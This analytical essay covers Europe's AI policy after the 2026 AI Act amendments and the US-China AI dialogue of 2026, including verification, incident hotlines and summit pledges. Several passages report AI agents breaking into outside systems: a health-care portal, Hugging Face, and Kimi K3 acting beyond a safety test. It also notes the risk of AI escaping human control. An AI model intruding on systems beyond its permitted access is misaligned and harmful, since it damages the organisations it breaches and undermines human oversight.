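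In April the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan. It called for up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and for the EU to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also promised to make the AI Act easier to follow.

In July more than 40 European chief executives, including those of ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In November the Commission proposed one after all, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

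#### What the Omnibus changed

The AI part of the EU's omnibus package became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, lawmakers split it from the rest of the package to meet that deadline. They were still negotiating changes to data protection and other laws when the AI part took effect.

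| Change to the AI Act | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing: rules apply from December 2027, 16 months late | Missing standards and industry pressure |
| AI in products such as medical devices: rules apply from August 2028, 12 months late | Missing standards and industry pressure |
| Companies must support staff training in AI, but need not ensure a sufficient level | Cost, especially for small companies |
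| Software that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as a safety component | Cost and legal clarity |
| Machinery gets its own AI rules | Overlap with existing product law |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material | Harm that such systems were already causing |
| The Commission's AI Office supervises more systems | Enforcement |

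The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames the delays on technical standards that were not ready and national authorities that were late setting up their systems for checking products. These problems were real. Without the standards, a company would have to guess how to prove, for example, that its data is good enough. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would have started earlier if the standards had arrived sooner.

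Missing standards don't fully explain the changes. The standards were already late in July 2025, when the Commission refused a pause. Lawmakers later replaced the link to standards with fixed dates, so the delay will last until December 2027 even if the standards are finished sooner. Missing standards also can't explain the weaker training duty. The proposal came after months of complaints from European companies and tariff threats from President Trump over digital rules, and nobody outside the Commission can say how much each mattered.

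*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, calls it misleading to say simply that the AI Act was delayed, because lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force and two new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers also did not postpone the duties for developers of the most capable models, which matters most for a race to superintelligence. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. European leaders eased the rules far more for companies that use AI in factories, hospitals and offices, where they hope Europe can compete, than for frontier laboratories, most of which are American.

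### Money for computing power

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were briefed by Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who warns about its dangers. *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the leaders had before them a note on Europe's reliance on foreign providers of computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models.

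Von der Leyen said the EU was now planning seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, and that its wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion (Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026)). European officials use "sovereignty" to mean being able to use technology without depending on foreign companies or governments. The €500 billion would come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget, and would pay for things like more computing power and Europe's own top models, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

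The €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs, although one headline presented it as a programme that the EU had launched. Von der Leyen promised that she would later propose a way to finance it. According to Stanciuc, even the gigafactories were stalling. If all seven had 100,000 chips each, they would need 700,000 in total, less than an eighth of what Nvidia was expected to make in 2026. The planned €30 billion, or $33 billion, is about a twentieth of what the four biggest American investors planned to spend on AI that year.

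Most of the chips would also come from the United States. In a trade agreement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. A European data centre using them would be under European law and safer from a foreign government's order to switch off a service, but the US government could still block sales of the next generation of chips.

### Four possible roles

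European governments disagree about whether to favour American technology or European alternatives. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reports on Ireland's defence of American technology. Many American companies have their European headquarters in Ireland and pay much of the country's corporate tax. France has pushed hardest for European alternatives.

AI Frontiers counts much of Europe among the "middle powers", advanced economies without a leading AI industry of their own, and argues that their options depend on what Washington and Beijing do. If both restrict access to their best models and chips, a middle power has to choose a patron and make itself useful and trustworthy. If both try to sell as much AI as they can, a middle power can deal with both and mainly needs something of value to sell in return. A middle power is worst off if the United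 States restricts its best technology while China offers cheaper technology freely, because it must then choose without knowing how much the difference will matter.

#### A third competitor

The best argument for Europe competing is that the United States and China may not always sell it their models. A country that runs its hospitals and army on foreign models would be vulnerable if the models' owner raised prices, changed them or cut off access. Chinese laboratories have kept close to the frontier with much less computing power than American ones, which is encouraging for Europe.

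Europe has about a third of China's computing power, and the EU can't direct investment across its 27 member countries the way Beijing can in China. Draghi found that European industry paid two to three times as much for electricity as American industry. Trying to match the frontier could also use up money that would do more good helping ordinary companies adopt AI. A model somewhat behind the frontier would meet much of Europe's need for independence at a lower cost, provided Europe controlled it and could run it in an emergency. It would not help much, however, if the United States or China gained a decisive strategic advantage.

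#### A partner in an American bloc

A Europe allied with Washington would get the best chips and models early, and could use ASML's machines as leverage. In the 2025 trade agreement, the EU said it planned to adopt American-style security rules to keep technology from leaking to countries of concern. This option makes the most sense for Europeans who think AI will be decisive in war and would much rather the United States had it than China.

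Washington can change the terms on which Europe gets advanced chips. Under the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, only ten of the EU's 27 members would have had easy access to them. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were among those facing limits. In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries, none of them in the EU, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. The other nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

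#### A rule-setter

Europe can set rules without building the best models, because the AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU. A developer may find it easier to follow European rules everywhere than to run two sets of safety procedures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

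A company can also keep its models out of the European market, as Meta did with a new one in 2024 because it found the EU's rules too unpredictable. Rules based on sales have limited reach over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory in California, and an intelligence explosion would probably start with such a model. European rules are therefore better suited to the dangers of AI products on the market than to the danger of losing control of an unreleased model.

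#### A broker

A broker could bring together governments that fear both American and Chinese dominance. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case for middle powers working together at Davos in January 2026, warning them that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Such a group could pool money for computing, test models jointly, and offer Washington and Beijing a place to meet. Its main weakness is having little to withhold. AI Frontiers concludes that middle powers control neither compute nor advanced models, which is broadly right but understates the leverage of the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines both powers want.

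### The Paris Call

Macron tried to act as a broker on 9 November 2026, when about 50 leaders, executives and researchers met in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The published lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian page says the declaration is open to new endorsements, so the three governments may have joined later. Only three of the EU's 27 members are on either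 list.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign Macron's Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The declaration creates no penalties and sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Its firmest commitment is that developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which the AI Act covers less well. Developers also promised to disclose known risks, but they will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signers agreed to publish test results that are not sensitive in a common format, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The signers only recognised the value of better arrangements for sharing warnings about serious incidents, and of "exploring whether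 a cooperation mechanism would help".

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement. The signers did commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognise. The AI Act already requires this in France, Finland and the Netherlands, so the promise adds little there. It could add more in a country that has no such law but later adopts one. At first, the signers could not publish one common text. "Verification" is among the urgent priorities in the Dutch version and in the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), but not in Canada's version.

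### Has Europe influenced Washington and Beijing?

European hosts have become less successful at getting the United States and China to sign the same text. In November 2023, both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States did not. Neither signed the Paris Call. The wording had not become more demanding, so American politics and the rivalry itself probably explain the change more than European diplomacy does.

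President Trump and Xi Jinping met in the United States in September 2026 without European mediation. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before the meeting, argued for channels between the two governments by citing their own fears and the AI models that had broken into outside systems that summer. Bessent's presence in Paris shows that Washington was willing to listen, but there is no public sign that anything Europeans proposed there changed Washington's or Beijing's position.

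Europe has clearly affected the race through the Netherlands. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and it later restricted some older models. These restrictions are a large part of why Huawei's chips are years behind Nvidia's. The Dutch imposed them largely at Washington's request, and Europe has not used the machines to bargain for anything of its own, such as guaranteed access to American chips or a safety agreement between the two powers. Washington's control over ASML's American parts would make such bargaining difficult, but the United States could not easily replace ASML.

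## Whether Washington and Beijing can cooperate while competing

The United States and China restarted official talks about AI in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They did not agree to slow down, and the United States tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

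### What makes cooperation hard

A government in a rivalry weighs its rival's gains as well as its own. Suppose a shared method of testing AI agents would be worth 5 to the United States and 8 to China, and each government subtracts a fraction w of its rival's gain from its own. The United States then values the method at 5 − 8w, which is positive only if w is below 0.625. Above that level, it turns down a method that would help it. Nobody can measure w, but it is probably higher between governments that believe they are in a race. It should be close to zero where the rival's gain does no harm, such as when China stops a terrorist from using AI to make a virus.

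Secrecy is another obstacle, because a government that reports an accident also tells its rival what its models can do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how American agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which new models to examine under the order Trump signed in June 2026. The agencies keep the benchmark secret because its threshold could reveal what they know about cyberattacks. For the same reason, they may not want to tell China which incidents they consider serious.

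Each side has also suspected that safety proposals are a trick to help the other. Trump called fears that AI could threaten humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and media called Dario Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese had more grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wanted Beijing to cooperate on safety while he also wanted to keep chips from Chinese companies. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants the two countries to exchange testing methods and incident reports. Cai warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States defined alone.

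#### Checking that a rival keeps its word

Arms control has worked best when each side could count the other's weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers rather than warheads, partly because satellites could count launchers. The convention against biological weapons, which both signed that year, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

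Satellite images can show where large AI data centres are, but not what the chips inside are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model it was training. The developer would keep training records, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to see whether the records matched the saved copies. They would need to examine only a sample of chips. If 1 percent of a country's chips were being used to break the rules, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

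Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are, and chips smuggled into China are unlikely to appear on an official list. Inspectors would also see commercial secrets, and better algorithms would let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips. Verification therefore looks feasible for a limit on the very largest training runs, at least for some years. Verifying a promise about how an army uses AI is much harder, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer studied a machine's recommendation or just clicked "approve".

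### What both sides could lose

Some dangers are hard for either country to handle alone. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside systems, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted beyond the limits of a safety test, as the German Marshall Fund recounts. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that governments could mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. For example, if an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from an American data centre.

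The centre also points to biological weapons, which AI might put within reach of small groups or even individuals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said in May that he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. The two countries share this interest, but acting on it would require more of China, because most of its best models are open-weight and cannot be withdrawn once published. Cai warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models.

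Chinese open models can also be useful to Americans. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against the OpenAI agents that were attacking his company. The models' safeguards blocked this, so the team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports.

An AI that escaped human control could harm people in both countries, no matter who built it. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 suggests that at least some people close to the Chinese leadership take this danger seriously.

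The two countries also share an interest in preventing an accidental nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An automated system might have treated the report as real. But requiring a human to decide helps only if that person has time to think and information the machine did not select.

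### Two lessons from the Cold War

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling nuclear technology. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would carry out inspections. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first, and the plan failed.

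Stalin might have refused any plan, since his scientists were already working on an atomic bomb. But the dispute over who should move first could easily recur with AI. An agreement to stop at today's level would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would want better access to chips before signing. Before supplying them, Washington would want proof that China was complying.

The United States had more success with a smaller step, telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, its locks for nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. This required no agreement or verification, and a lock on a Soviet weapon made Americans safer without making the weapon more powerful.

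Few AI safety methods are easy to separate from capability. For example, training that makes a model follow its owner's instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Even when safety technology is harmless, a government may refuse it because it distrusts the country offering it. When the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons after 2001, Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

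### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The table lists the main official meetings at which the two governments discussed AI. None produced a treaty. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.

| Meeting | Public record | What they undertook to do | How their accounts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries | Nothing specific | Washington raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing objected to chip restrictions |
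| Lima, November 2024 | A sentence on nuclear weapons | Keep humans in control of decisions to use them | Little, since Chinese scholars also call it a consensus |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A Chinese announcement and American interviews | Hold talks | Bessent stressed keeping models from non-state actors, and Beijing stressed development and governance |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two nearly identical texts | Hold another exchange and open a channel for incidents | Washington wrote "SI" and Beijing wrote "AI" |
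| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent's account in an interview | Involve humans in military decisions | Bessent described a military rule, and Xi called more broadly for human control |

#### The talks of 2024

The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva, while China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. That year each government also supported the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI.

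According to the White House, Xi and President Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November. This narrow commitment leaves both armed forces free to use AI to detect missiles, choose targets and advise commanders. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries agree on more detailed limits and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

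Days after the Lima meeting, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models. Its members included nine countries and the European Union, but not China. China had no such official institute, and Chinese institutions formed a rough equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025. American and Chinese testers therefore had no regular official meeting to compare methods.

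The Geneva channel lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials staffed it, rather than institutions with technical knowledge and authority over AI. A simpler explanation is that the new administration did not want the talks. Geopolitechs describes the administration as lukewarm about them and more interested in chips.

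#### Rival plans for the world

In July 2025 the two governments published competing plans within three days of each other. America's AI Action Plan included a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan gave the United Nations the central role and promised help for poorer countries. It also called for risk testing and sharing information about threats, but did not require any country to limit its AI.

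Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries. No major Western democracy joined. According to Roytburg, China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The organisation could help spread AI and perhaps common testing methods, but it can't settle anything between the United States and China while only China is a member.

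#### Beijing and Washington, 2026

China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at first. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on "when we are competing with each other".

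The first round took place in September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Amodei and Sam Altman asked the Security Council for shared rules. Amodei proposed starting with promises every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check on one another and, finally, a worldwide alert system. Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside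 him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

That week's agreement set no limits, so it did not go against Trump's position. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced an "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same terms but said the next round would be in November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term China's English text did not use.

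The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts cited in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

#### A hotline without instructions

Some people compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline agreement had an annex specifying the equipment and the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. By contrast, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which AI incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according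 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A government also can't warn of an incident it does not know about. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health-care portal in June 2026, but Australia's government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the news took that long to reach an ally, quick warnings to China would probably need a law requiring companies to report incidents to their own government immediately.

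A channel is also useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow subject, informed by a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. China cancelled a round of those maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. Regular meetings can therefore survive a dispute but still be suspended while it lasts.

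#### Shenzhen

On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development.

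Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. "Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a binding limit to an exchange of advice.

The pledge on military AI is more specific, but Bessent described it in two ways. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an operation, so thousands of drones could then choose targets by themselves. *Trump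 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Even the narrower version goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

At the same summit, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump has consistently objected to international rules that might hold American companies back. His officials have negotiated measures that would not delay any AI model: warnings, exchanges of information and a principle for the armed forces.

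Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was unusually friendly, given that Washington had just moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him, "As long as you and I are in charge ..."

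Beijing wanted looser chip controls and got tighter ones, yet it kept talking. This suggests that export controls do not rule out a dialogue. It does not show that China would accept limits on its own AI while the controls remain, because China gave up very little by talking. An understanding that depends on two leaders' friendship may also end when one of them leaves office, as the Geneva talks did.

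### Who brought whom to the table

Bessent says China agreed to the talks because the United States was ahead. The timing gives this some support. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and the two presidents agreed to the talks a month later. Just before they met, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing and how global its risks had become.

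But people in China had called for talks before anyone there had seen Mythos. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the governments to revive their dialogue. In February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. China had also joined the Geneva talks two years earlier. These examples fit the opposite reading, that cooperation was possible all along and that talk of a race delayed it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues that the race narrative increases mistrust and weakens incentives for safety. In September, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

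There is stronger evidence that Beijing was willing to talk than that it was willing to make concessions. Scholars and former officials can call for cooperation without committing their government to it. If Mythos changed any minds, it may have done so in Washington, which had shown less interest in talks. American officials were worried enough about the hacking abilities of new models to set up a voluntary testing programme in June.

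Trump's remark to Fox News is direct evidence that a sense of competition makes him less willing to accept guardrails, but it does not show that race talk caused the whole delay. The two countries fought a trade war in 2025, and the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that followed, so both governments may simply have added AI to the agenda once relations improved.

The current trade truce between Washington and Beijing runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapses and the AI talks continue, that would suggest both governments value the talks for their own sake. If the talks stop too, they probably happened only because relations had improved.

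### What comes next

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Tariffs and the truce are likely to take up much of the meeting. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

Asia Society expects the AI talks to take at least one or two years and to produce a set of technical and political channels rather than a single treaty. In its view, the main practical problem is that the people who understand frontier models aren't the ones with authority. In the United States, CAISI has the most testing experience but can't stop a release. The White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. Bessent has the president's confidence but few staff working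 on AI. In China, several ministries share responsibility for AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

The talks could start with nuclear and biological risks. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers since 2024, and China's voluntary safety framework also lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. Cybersecurity is at least as urgent, but harder to discuss, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing technology.

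The United Nations wants something much broader. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, but may not let inspectors into its laboratories. Either country could veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. The General Assembly could adopt a framework without their support, but could not force them to follow it. A framework that asked only for incident reports and common testing methods would have a better chance with both, because their own talks already cover those subjects.

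### What real cooperation would look like

Another friendly summit would say little about whether the two governments can cooperate on AI. These steps would say more, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. They publish a shared definition of a serious incident, name the offices that will handle alerts, and hold a drill.
2. Official testers from both countries run the same safety tests on an open-weight model and compare results. They could use Kimi K3.1 Pro without either government revealing a secret.
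3. They put the military pledge in writing and say whether it covers individual strikes or only major operations.
4. One government reports an accident that the other did not already know about.
5. They keep the channel open during a crisis over Taiwan or trade.
6. They limit something valuable, such as the size of the largest training runs, and let the other side check.

The first three would require little of either government and could happen within a year. The fourth would be stronger evidence, because the government making the report would embarrass itself and reveal something about its models. The last would require a way to account for nearly all the advanced chips in both countries, including smuggled ones. It would also require the United States to give up some of the speed its lead in chips provides, and China to accept a limit while it was still behind.
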